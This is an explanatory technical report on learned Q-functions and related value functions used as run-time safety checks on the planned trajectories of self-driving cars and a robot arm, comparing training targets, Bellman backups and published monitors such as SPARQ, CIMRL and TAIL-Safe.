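# Learned Q-functions as run-time safety checks on planned trajectories in autonomous driving

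## The planned trajectory, the run-time check and the Q-function

A run-time monitor is a component that checks another component's output while the system is in use. In a self-driving car, it can check the planned trajectory, which is the path and speeds the car is about to follow over the next few seconds. Engineers have built such checks from traffic rules, from physical models of where other road users could go, and from neural networks. A learned Q-function is a check of the last kind, a network that takes in the traffic scene and a plan and returns a number for how safe the plan is, ideally fast enough for the car to drop the plan before acting on it. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results.

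### One planning cycle

The car's software repeats the same sequence several times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser range-finding) supply raw measurements, which the perception system turns into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. The prediction system estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability for each. The planner uses the objects, the predictions and the route to produce a candidate plan, which is a series of positions and headings for the ego (the car being planned for). A controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands until the next cycle replaces the plan with a new one.

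The check runs between the planner and the controller. In the driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026), a recovery trajectory reaches the tracking controller only after it passes verification, and the car brakes if no candidate passes. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts the states a command would lead to over a fixed number of steps. If any of those states breaks a safety limit or makes the mission infeasible, the system replaces the command with a fallback, in this case cautious lane-following at reduced speed.

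Some newer systems use one network for most of the sequence. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, takes in camera images and outputs a 6.4-second trajectory. Such systems still output a trajectory, which a monitor can check.

### Why a second component checks the plan

One reason is that a learned planner gives no readable account of why it chose a plan. Alpamayo does print a sentence of reasoning with every trajectory ("slow down for the red light"), but these sentences can't always be trusted. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory in simulation and annotated them by hand. A third of the sentences were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that was not in the scene, such as a lead vehicle that was really in the next lane. In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable sentences, the trajectory did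 not follow the stated manoeuvre. These 26 included 7 of the group's 9 unsafe trajectories, so comparing the reasoning with the trajectory can catch unsafe plans, but it would have missed the other two, which matched their stated reasons. The scenes were picked for variety, so the rates describe this benchmark rather than ordinary driving.

Companies have drawn a similar conclusion about opaque planners. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces, and Waymo (2026) calls this layer AI-based and non-negotiable. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said the layer is needed because even the best models still hallucinate. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end software with a second, safety-certified stack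 for perception and planning. The companies' descriptions of their own products are evidence of what they build, but not of how well it works.

The other reason is that a planner can avoid only the road users in its input. If perception drops a pedestrian from the object list, even a flawless planner can plan a path through the pedestrian, and that plan will score well on every measure computed from the list. A monitor that reads the same list will miss the pedestrian too, so it needs another source of information, such as a radar return that the car discarded because the camera showed nothing there. Even then, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles, points out that a sensing failure shared by the check and the fallback can invalidate both.

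### States, actions and values

The *state* $s$ describes the situation, and an *action* $a$ is what the agent does next. After each action comes a *reward* $r$, a number that is high for good outcomes and low for bad ones. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onward if the policy picks every action. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onward if the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy would have picked it, and follows the policy afterwards.

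$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything uncertain. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the ego approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb, with a 10% chance of stepping out. The ego can keep its speed (reward 2 for this step) or slow down (reward 1). After that the policy is to brake if the pedestrian steps out and otherwise to drive on for a reward of 2. From full speed the braking comes too late, and the collision costs 100. From the lower speed the car stops in time, for a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

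- Keep speed: $2 + 0.9 \times (0.1 \times (-100) + 0.9 \times 2) = -5.38$
- Slow down: $1 + 0.9 \times (0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 2) = 2.62$

Slowing gives up one point now but has a much higher Q-value. The state's value depends on the policy. It is 2.62 if the policy always slows here and −1.38 if it chooses by coin toss. The sum is easy in this toy case, but on a real street nobody can list the states or their probabilities, so a neural network has to estimate the values from examples.

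### A whole trajectory as the action

In the textbook setting, an action lasts one short step, perhaps a tenth of a second of steering and acceleration. A plan that brakes in time and one that never brakes can both start by keeping speed for that long. A monitor cannot distinguish them by the Q-value of this first step, because that value depends on what the policy would do next, not on the rest of the plan.

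Treating the entire candidate plan $\tau$ as the action avoids this problem. The function becomes $Q(s,\tau)$, and for the length of the plan there are no later ego choices to average over, although the movements of other road users remain uncertain. Two plans with identical first steps can get very different scores, and software can score a batch of plans for the same scene and compare them. A reinforcement-learning agent would normally take the action with the highest Q-value, whereas a monitor may only compare the score of the plan it receives with a threshold.

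In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) train a network called SPARQ on a rule-based safety score. They call the network only "reminiscent of a Q-function" because the score depends on the ego vehicle's plan. The plan serves as the action, and the perceived scene and information about any perception failure serve as the observation. This description does not require learning by trial and error, and SPARQ does not use it.

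Treating the plan as one action means the score leaves out whatever happens after the plan ends, unless the designers add an estimate for it. For example, a four-second plan that ends at speed just short of a stopped lorry contains no collision. The score may also be low solely because of a danger in the final second that replanning would have removed, since the car rarely follows a plan to its end before the next cycle replaces it.

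### Which errors matter

Perception errors are common and most are harmless, so the check relies on a score instead of braking whenever another monitor reports an error. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast a missed parked car far from the ego's planned trajectory, which changes nothing, with a missed pedestrian on that trajectory, which can be fatal. They call the second kind of error *task-relevant* because it makes the plan itself dangerous.

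In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) measured how often a change in perception affects braking. They ran the same object detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 frames of recorded driving and fed both outputs to a simple braking controller. The higher resolution changed the braking loss, a penalty for braking too little or unnecessarily, in only 273 frames. In one of these, the high-resolution run detected a bus that the low-resolution run had missed. The bus was outside the ego vehicle's path, but its position estimated from the image was inside it, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. The count is low partly because the controller has only three commands (keep speed, decelerate, brake hard), so small changes in perception don't change the command. Still, if a monitor had raised an alarm at every difference between the two outputs, most of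 its alarms would have been for differences that didn't affect the braking loss.

The same distinction holds for errors of prediction. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that the software expects to stay in its lane. The misprediction matters if the car turns into the ego's lane, but if it turns away, the ego is, if anything, safer, even though the prediction was just as wrong. The paper's detector uses the planner's cost, a number that rises as things get worse for the ego. The prediction network supplies a set of possible futures, each with its cost. A moment later, the ego computes the cost of what actually happened, and the detector fires if that cost ranks near the top of the predicted ones. The planner has already computed nearly everything the detector needs, so the check adds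 less than 0.1 milliseconds.

Farid and colleagues tested this on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, which they had labelled by eye. At its best setting, the detector flagged 8.4% of the harmless stretches and missed 7.9% of the harmful ones. Another detector, which flagged any improbable behaviour by the other car regardless of the consequences, flagged 45.9% of the harmless stretches and missed 24.5% of the harmful ones. This is good evidence for judging errors by their effect on the plan. The method reacts late by design, because it has to wait until the other car's behaviour has raised the cost. It also assumes that the perceived positions are correct, so a pedestrian the perception system missed adds nothing to the cost.

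### The modular forerunner of 2023

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) addressed the missing pedestrian directly in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their pipeline, a fault detector identifies which perception module has failed and how. A scene generator then builds a corrected version of the surroundings, for instance by restoring an obstacle that radar detected and the camera missed. They call this the plausible scene; the SPARQ work calls it the *monitored scene*, to distinguish it from the *perceived scene* that the planner used. Finally, a risk estimator assesses how much worse the same plan performs in the corrected scene.

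For that last part a prediction network samples 1,000 futures in each scene, and a cost function turns each future into a number that is higher when the ego comes closer to trouble. Let $A$ be the cost in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in the corrected one. The *relative scenario risk* is

$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta),$$

the probability that the corrected scene is dangerous given that the perceived scene looked acceptable. The threshold $\theta$ is not a fixed distance or time. It adapts to the scene, sitting at the level below which, say, 95% of the perceived-scene costs fall. Take an invented case: if the missing car is on a crossing course and 97% of the corrected futures exceed $\theta$, the risk is close to 0.97 and the alarm, set at 0.9, goes off. If the missing car is parked two streets away, the two sets of costs look alike and the alarm stays silent. Heavy traffic that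 perception has seen correctly raises both sets together, so it does not set off the alarm either.

The test used 100 hand-designed scenarios in the nuPlan simulator with injected faults: missing obstacles, ghost obstacles, wrong speeds or headings, and errors in the car's position on its map. A scenario counted as dangerous if it led to a collision. At its best setting, the estimator caught 22 of the 24 dangerous scenarios and raised 5 false alarms among the other 76, for a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.81. A worst-case check, which assumed both cars would steer towards a collision, had a recall of 0.96, but about three in four of its alarms were false.

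There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The experiment used a stand-in for the scene generator that added small random errors to the simulator's true positions, so the test provides little evidence of how the pipeline would handle a poor reconstruction. The method's statistical guarantee also does not support the measured alarm counts at the best setting. That setting puts $\theta$ at the 99% level, but 1,000 samples leave a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so the published formula gives a guaranteed minimum risk of zero.

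Speed is another concern. One evaluation took an average of 0.29 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and 0.22 of those seconds went into predicting the other road users. Antonante and colleagues called the method "run-time capable" and expected a faster predictor to cut the time sharply. A year later Chakraborty and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2023 paper, judged the modular pipeline too slow to run online. The later judgment seems fairer for the system as built, because 0.29 seconds allows only three or four checks a second, and a monitor ought to run faster than the planner it checks. A learned Q-function is attractive because the slow simulation and scoring can happen beforehand, and a small network can learn to reproduce the result.

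### False alarms and missed dangers

A monitor can err by flagging a safe plan (a false alarm) or by passing an unsafe one (a missed danger).

If the monitor misses a danger, the car continues towards the collision as if there were no monitor. Each false alarm does less harm, but false alarms can be far more frequent. They make the car brake hard on an open road, which forces the driver behind to react and frustrates passengers when it keeps happening. The manoeuvre that replaces the plan may also be unsafe. In *AutoAgent0*, emergency braking does not have to pass the test applied to ordinary candidates, so a false alarm can replace a sound plan with an unverified one.

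Missed dangers and false alarms are each easy to eliminate alone. A monitor that always fires misses nothing, as Farid and colleagues note, but it would also keep the car from driving. Keeping both errors low is difficult when danger is rare. Only 3.5% of the stretches in their test were harmful, so at the error rates given above, the best detector they compared would raise roughly 210 false alarms and about 83 correct ones.

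A correct alarm must also come early enough to be useful. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, recommends that monitors fire before the safety margin has run out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking. In the 2023 experiments, the first alarm came a median of 3 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in that time, which is normally enough to stop on a dry road if the fallback begins at once.

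## What the score stands for: a rule score, an expected cost or a worst margin

The meaning of a learned safety score depends on its *training target*, the number the network learns to reproduce for each example. Some developers take that number from a program that has already scored the whole plan. Others use the average safety cost the car will accumulate from this moment on, or the smallest distance it will keep from a collision. A monitor can compare any of these scores with a threshold, but they can rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

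### A copy of a whole-plan score

SPARQ has the simplest target. A slow program applies traffic rules to the whole candidate plan $\tau$ in the monitored scene $s_m$ and returns a score $R$. The network receives the perceived scene $s_p$, a message $z$ about the missed agent, and the plan. It learns to output the band into which the program's score falls:

$$f_\theta(s_p, z, \tau) \approx \text{band}\,[R(s_m, \tau)]$$

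Chakraborty and colleagues note that the network could equally well predict the score itself instead of a band. Either way, this is ordinary supervised learning. Each example's right answer is fixed before training starts, so the network's early mistakes don't affect the answers it learns from later. The target doesn't include a sum of later costs or depend on a policy that takes over after the plan.

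The drawback is that the score's meaning and faults both come from the rule program. The score is neither a probability nor a distance. The network outputs one number per band, and software can convert these numbers into probabilities, but they express the network's uncertainty about which band the program would assign, so a 90% probability for the worst band does not mean a 90% chance of a collision. The program also scores each plan against a forecast in which cars keep to their lanes and pedestrians keep their speed, so a small chance that a pedestrian turns into the road does not lower the score.

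### The expected cost of what follows

A risk critic does take such chances into account. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one for robots that have to learn a task without breaking things. Their cost $c$ is 1 if a state violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at the first violation. The risk value of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is the expected discounted sum of these costs under the policy $\pi$:

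$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\gamma^2 c_{t+2}+\dots\,]$$

Since the episode ends at the first violation, at most one of the costs can be 1. If $\gamma = 1$, the sum is the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller $\gamma$, it also depends on when the violation happens. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a collision that is certain to happen in ten steps has a risk value of 0.60, the same as a 60% chance of a collision right now. Discounting makes some sense for a monitor, because a distant danger leaves more time to change the plan, but a threshold of 0.1 no longer corresponds to a 10% chance of a collision.

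Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, adapted the method to driving at the self-driving company Nuro. An action in their system is a trajectory chosen from a set that a separate motion generator proposes. One critic, $Q_{\text{task}}$, estimates the expected discounted reward for the driving task, such as progress along the route. The other, $Q_{\text{risk}}$, estimates the expected discounted safety cost. This cost $C$ can reflect how severe an event is, so $Q_{\text{risk}}$ need not be a probability and can exceed 1. For example, an immediate 2% chance of an event with cost 100 gives a risk value of 2. The last layer of the risk network keeps its output non-negative because safety costs are never negative.

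Computing this sum directly would require following every possible future to its end. Recovery RL avoids this with a recursion that looks only one step ahead:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,]$$

If the current step is a violation, the value is 1, whatever happens later. Otherwise, the value is $\gamma$ times the average value of the next step. A *Bellman backup* turns this equation into a training rule. For each recorded step, the program computes the right-hand side using the network's current estimate for the next state, then moves the estimate for the current step towards this target. Engineers call this *bootstrapping*, because the network learns partly from its own estimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues compute the target with a separate copy of the network, a common way to stop it from shifting with every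 update.

### Rare collisions and the Tree Backup

One-step backups propagate the effect of a collision to earlier steps slowly. Suppose a recorded drive ends in a collision at step 5, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and all estimates starting at zero. The first sweep corrects only step 5, raising its value to 1, and the second raises step 4 to 0.95. Step 0 reaches its correct value of $0.95^5 = 0.77$ only in the sixth sweep. Real training is slower because each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target, and any error in one estimate passes to the steps before it. Collisions are also rare, so most updates copy one near-zero estimate onto another.

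Booher and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing Recovery RL's one-step backup, which they expected to make learning slow and biased. Thananjeyan and colleagues had dealt with the shortage of violations by first training the critic on stored data that included deliberate violations, such as a simulated agent hitting the walls of a maze.

CIMRL uses the *Tree Backup*, an older algorithm that starts from the last step of a recorded episode and works backwards. For a step without a violation, the target $G_t$ is

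$$G_t=\gamma\,[\,p\,G_{t+1}+(1-p)\,\bar{Q}_{t+1}\,]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the current policy would pick the trajectory the car followed next in the recording. For that trajectory, the formula uses what happened afterwards. Nobody knows what would have happened on the other candidate trajectories, so for those it uses $\bar{Q}_{t+1}$, the average of the network's risk estimates, weighted by how likely the policy is to pick each one.

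In the example above, suppose the policy would repeat each recorded choice with probability 0.8. Each step backwards multiplies the collision's cost by $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$, so step 0 gets a target of $0.76^5$, or about 0.25, in the first sweep. That is still below the correct value, because the estimates for the other trajectories start at zero. If the policy has since learned to avoid the choices that led to the collision, the probabilities of repeating them are small and the old collision hardly affects the target. This is correct, because the risk value should describe the current policy rather than the one that made the recording.

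Simulators usually cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, even if the traffic situation has not resolved. Booher and colleagues therefore use the network's own estimate as the target for the last step. A dangerous situation cut off one second before impact can still get a high risk value, but only if the network has learned to recognise such situations from other recordings.

### A mismatch in CIMRL's printed formula

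Recovery RL's recursion has two cases. If the step is a violation, the target is its cost, and otherwise it is the discounted value of what comes next. Booher and colleagues also print two cases, but with another condition:

$$G_t=\begin{cases}C(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)\le\epsilon\\ \text{discounted future risk} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ is the threshold above which the system treats a trajectory as unsafe. The condition depends only on the network's estimate, not on whether a violation has happened. Booher and colleagues write that they disregard risk beyond the "initial failure event determined by the risk value function", in line with Recovery RL. In Recovery RL, however, an actual violation ends the episode, regardless of the critic's estimate.

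The difference affects the training targets around a collision. At the step just before one, the cost is still zero. If the network rates this step as low-risk, the printed target is also zero, so training keeps the estimate low. At the collision, a low estimate gives the correct target, the cost. But once the estimate has risen above $\epsilon$, the target becomes the value of whatever follows the collision and leaves out the cost. Reversing the inequality doesn't repair the formula, because the target would then leave out the cost of any collision that the network rated as low-risk. Testing for a violation, instead of comparing the estimate with $\epsilon$, would restore Recovery RL's rule.

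The printed method has two smaller oddities. Its formula discounts twice the risk of the trajectories not taken, while the task formula discounts it once. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the extra discount makes each of these trajectories look about 5% less risky than it should at every step. The printed algorithm also trains the risk critic only on steps from states where the critic already rated every available trajectory as unsafe, so a critic that starts out too optimistic would collect few steps to train on.

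These may all be mistakes in the description of a program that works as intended. CIMRL did collide less often in simulation than the imitation-trained planner that supplied its trajectories, but the two differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the risk critic. Recovery RL's equation is a better starting point for reimplementing the method.

### The worst margin on the way

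Expected cost treats a plan that clears a pedestrian by a hand's breadth and one that clears her by two metres alike, unless the designers add a cost for near misses. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, uses distance directly. Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, for instance the distance in metres to the nearest road user, with a negative number if the two overlap. The value of a state is the smallest margin from now on, under the best possible driving:

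$$V(s)=\max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

If $V(s)$ is positive, some way of driving avoids a collision, and if it is negative, none does. With a minimum, a long stretch of safe driving can't make up for one bad moment, as it could in a sum of rewards. Ahmed and Begum, whose robot monitor is described below, chose a minimum because one violation spoils the whole run.

The classical way to compute $V$ divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the collisions. Designers train a network instead because the grid grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five. Two cars, each with a position on the road, a heading and a speed, already need eight unless the designers simplify the description.

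Training runs into another difficulty. Without a discount, the recursion is

$$V(s)=\min\{\,g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This equation can have false solutions. Suppose the margin is 2 m everywhere, so that the correct value is 2, but the network estimates −5 for every state. The right-hand side is then $\min\{2, -5\} = -5$, which agrees with the estimate, and training would never correct it.

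Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\,\min\{\,g(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the false estimate of −5 now gives $0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times (-5) = -4.65$, and further updates raise it toward the correct value of 2. Each sweep shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This makes the update a *contraction*, which guarantees that there is only one solution and that repeated updates approach it. The discount can also be interpreted as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends at each step, in which case only the present margin counts.

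The equation works for problems too large to solve on a grid. Fisac and colleagues used it on a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024). *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies a discounted Q-function of this family to emergency driving manoeuvres and includes a proof of the contraction.

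### TAIL-Safe, a monitor built on the worst margin

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use a worst-margin value as a run-time monitor, though for a robot arm and not for a car. The arm picks up objects with a policy that it learned from demonstrations. At each step, a function $h$ combines three scores: whether the object is in view, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. The result lies between −1 and 1, with positive numbers meaning that success still looks possible. The Q-value follows the recursion

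$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\min\{\,h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\,\}$$

If a proposed action has a negative value, the monitor adjusts the action in small steps that raise the value until it is no longer negative. Apart from the sign convention and the fixed policy, the recursion has the form that Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues proposed in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. The recursion is also a contraction.

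To get examples of failure, Ahmed and Begum ran the policy about 500 times per task in a visual replica of the workspace, with objects moved and noise added to the actions. About 40% of these runs failed. Because the runs were complete, they could start from +1 for success or −1 for failure at the end of each run and work backwards through the recursion, without bootstrapping.

Ahmed and Begum presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Under disturbances, the arm succeeded in 20 to 25% of runs without the monitor and in all runs with it, on two tasks, both in simulation and on the real robot. These figures call for some caution because two of the unaided rates, 23.3% of 200 runs and 25% of 50, don't correspond to whole numbers of runs. For this report, the comparison between $Q$ and the momentary score $h$ alone is more useful. Over all steps, the two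 distinguished safe from unsafe states equally well. On steps where $h$ looked fine but the run later failed, $Q$ distinguished them about three times as well as $h$ did. Looking ahead therefore adds information that the present margin lacks, at least for this robot.

### What the discount does to the margin

Both discounted equations change the number that the network learns, but in different ways. The table shows the values they give, with $\gamma = 0.95$, for drives of 100 steps in which the car has 2 m of clearance except where stated. Both calculations use plain distances in metres and leave out TAIL-Safe's extra ±1 at the end of a run.

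| Drive | True worst margin | Fisac and colleagues' equation | TAIL-Safe's recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 m clear | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| Passes a cyclist at 0.3 m at step 5 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Certain collision (−0.5 m) at step 5 | −0.50 | 0.07 | −0.39 |

The most worrying entry is the 0.07 from Fisac and colleagues' equation, because a monitor with a threshold of zero would accept it even though a collision is certain. It comes from $0.774 \times (-0.5) + 0.226 \times 2 = 0.07$, where 0.774 is $0.95^5$, the probability that the imaginary episode lasts until step 5. In the other 22.6% of cases it ends while the car is still 2 m clear, and these cases outweigh the collision. With these margins, the sign is correct only for collisions up to four steps ahead. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 extends this to 22 steps.

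Hsu and colleagues point out this weakness in general terms. They extended the equation to tasks in which the agent must also reach a goal, and proved that the discounted safe set for these tasks never includes an unsafe state. The earlier safety-only equation has no such guarantee. The imaginary ending explains the difference, because an early end counts as a failure if the agent has to reach a goal but as a success if it only has to avoid collisions. The usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) do for the comparison method in *λ-Reachability*. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes another way to combine discounts with safe sets.

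TAIL-Safe's recursion multiplies each future margin by a positive number and takes the minimum, so the value is negative exactly when some margin is negative. But this also shrinks positive margins, and it shrinks later ones more. In the table, the last step of the drive determines the value of both safe drives ($2 \times 0.95^{100} = 0.01$), so the close pass has no effect on it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting that Ahmed and Begum use, the two drives get different values, 0.73 and 0.29. Even then, a positive value depends on the time left in the run as well as the clearance.

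Ahmed and Begum justify the discount differently, arguing that with $\gamma = 1$ every state would get the worst margin of the run, which would remove the difference between states close to danger and states that are clearly safe. This is only partly right, because an undiscounted value still distinguishes a 0.3 m pass from a 2 m one. It can't distinguish a state one step before a failure from one fifty steps before it, so the discount adds information about time. Ahmed and Begum also found that a measure of how well the value separates safe from unsafe states shifted by less than one percentage point when they changed $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99, which is consistent with the value's sign not depending on $\gamma$.

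However, the paper also contains a second formula for the labels, which omits both the discount and the ±1 for the outcome. If $h$ stays positive during a run but the task still fails, one formula gives the run's steps positive labels and the other gives them negative labels. Looking ahead is supposed to help on these runs in particular.

Most of these complications disappear if the safety signal is only yes or no. Ganai and colleagues show that the two discounted equations are then identical. Both also match Recovery RL's recursion, which sets the value to 1 at a violation and otherwise to $\gamma$ times the next value. The difference between an expected cost and a worst margin therefore comes from the margin being graded, and averaging a graded quantity over several possible futures creates a separate problem.

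### Two plans in opposite order

Suppose the planner produces two candidate plans. Plan A has a 2% chance of a collision at step 5 and otherwise keeps the car 2 m clear of everyone. Under plan B, the car never collides but passes a cyclist at 0.3 m. A collision has a cost of 1 and counts as a margin of −0.5 m, and the discount factor for the expected cost is 0.95.

| Target | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
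|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score on the most likely future | no collision | no collision | depends on other rules |
| Expected discounted cost | 0.015 | 0 | B |
| Mean worst margin | 1.95 m | 0.3 m | A |
| Worst margin in any possible future | −0.5 m | 0.3 m | B |

The expected cost of plan A is $0.02 \times 0.95^5 = 0.015$. Its mean worst margin is $0.98 \times 2 + 0.02 \times (-0.5) = 1.95$ m. The discounted safety Bellman equation gives the same order, with values of about 1.96 for A and 0.68 for B. A rule score that depends on a single forecast misses the 2% chance, so the choice between the plans would depend on less important rules, such as those on progress.

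On these numbers plan A is clearly worse, because one plan like it in fifty ends in a collision, yet the mean worst margin ranks it above plan B. Rejecting plans with a mean margin below zero would not help much, because the chance of a collision would have to exceed 80% before plan A was rejected. Making collisions count for more is not practical either, because at a 2% chance, a collision would have to count as about −83 m for A to rank below B.

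Ganai and colleagues make a similar objection to worst-margin values in random environments. There, the equation gives an average of the worst outcomes, which they consider of little use when a constraint must never be broken. For such cases they recommend the yes-or-no signal, which makes the value the probability of a violation. The alternative is to assume the worst instead of averaging, as in the last row of the table. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an equation that combines the two approaches by averaging over random events and assuming a disturbance that always works against the agent. Assuming the worst also has a drawback, since plan B would fail too if the cyclist could swerve by 0.3 m.

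Expected cost can also miss a risk. It rates plan B as perfectly safe, which is true only if the car has measured the cyclist's position to within a few centimetres and the cyclist rides straight. If the simulated cyclists in the training data never wobble, the critic can't learn that real ones do. Adding a penalty of just over 0.02 for coming within half a metre would make B score worse than A. The right penalty is hard to set, but choosing one at least makes the designers state openly how many close passes they consider as bad as one collision.

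### How the car drives after the first plan

Expected costs and worst margins both cover what happens after the present action, so they depend on how the car is assumed to drive from then on. Suppose the danger in plan A comes from a pedestrian who steps out at step 3, two steps before the possible impact. If the car is assumed to follow the plan without reacting, the risk value is 0.015. If it brakes in time three times out of four, the value falls to 0.004, and if it always brakes in time, the value is zero. A monitor with a threshold of 0.01 would reject the same plan under the first assumption and accept it under the other two.

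The systems make different assumptions about this driver. Fisac and colleagues take the maximum over all later actions, so a positive value (discounting aside) means a perfect driver could still avoid a collision. Ahmed and Begum evaluate the robot's own fixed policy, without help from the monitor. In Recovery RL, the driver is the complete system, including the recovery policy that takes over when the risk is high. CIMRL's formulas weight the next choices by the recovery policy alone, whose only objective is to minimise risk, even though the task policy drives whenever a safe trajectory is available. This can understate the risk in ordinary driving.

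CIMRL's network takes in a trajectory several seconds long, but in the tests on Waymax, a driving simulator, the system chose a new trajectory every half second. The target therefore covers only the first half second of the trajectory and then whatever the policy does next, so two trajectories that share their first half second have the same true risk value, however much they differ later. A low $Q_{\text{risk}}$ means it is safe to start on the trajectory, provided the system chooses well from then on. SPARQ's rule score, by contrast, covers the plan to its end and needs no assumption about later driving.

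A monitor that checks a new plan several times a second has to determine whether the fallback will still work if the car follows the plan until the next check. It doesn't have to establish that the whole plan is safe. Training should therefore assume that the car's actual fallback takes over at the next check. If training assumes a perfect driver who can swerve into the next lane, but the fallback only brakes, the monitor will accept plans from which braking can no longer save the car. If training assumes a planner that never reacts to danger, the monitor will raise alarms over hazards that light braking at the next cycle would have removed.

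## SPARQ: a network trained to reproduce a rule-based safety score

SPARQ's training target covers the whole candidate plan but nothing after it, so the meaning of its score depends on the rule program that supplied the target and the scenes in which that program ran. Chakraborty and colleagues designed the network to replace most of a slower four-part pipeline. A perception monitor detects that the car's perception has failed, a scene generator builds the monitored scene, a safety monitor scores the candidate plan in that scene, and a recovery planner looks for a better plan if the score is poor. SPARQ replaces the last three parts and relies on the message from the perception monitor, which remains a separate component.

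### What the network receives

The network receives the candidate plan, the perceived scene and the monitor's message. The perceived scene consists of a map and the recent movements of the ego and of every road user that the car has detected. The message gives the estimated position and velocity of a missed agent. The network never receives the monitored scene, so it has to infer how the missed agent changes the situation. Learning to predict where everyone will go next and which rules the plan would then break is harder than adding the missed agent to a list of road users, which an ordinary program could easily do.

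SPARQ needs the kind of perception monitor that Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone built in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022). Their system organises diagnostic information about the perception software in a graph, then uses the graph to detect faults and identify which part has failed. They tested it in a simulator on Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source driving software, where it added very little computing time. Chakraborty and colleagues cite this work when they write that such monitors can often roughly locate a missed obstacle.

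The program that prepares SPARQ's training data, however, copies the missed road user's true state into the message without adding any error. A real monitor might place a pedestrian two metres from her true position, which can be enough to put her in the ego's lane when she is on the pavement, or the reverse. The training data contains no such errors, so the network has not been trained to score more cautiously when the message is imprecise.

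The training data also contain only one kind of failure, a single missed agent, whereas the 2023 pipeline of Antonante and colleagues handled several others as well. Chakraborty and colleagues do not mention whether the message distinguishes a pedestrian from a car. The rule program forecasts the two differently, so without that information the network would have to infer the type of agent from speed and location.

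### From the inputs to three numbers

SPARQ is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It first converts every input into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that later layers can compare and combine. PointNet, a network designed for unordered sets of points, converts the map, which consists of points along lanes, crossings and other road features. Small general-purpose networks convert the other inputs. SPARQ then adds numbers that mark each embedding's time and place.

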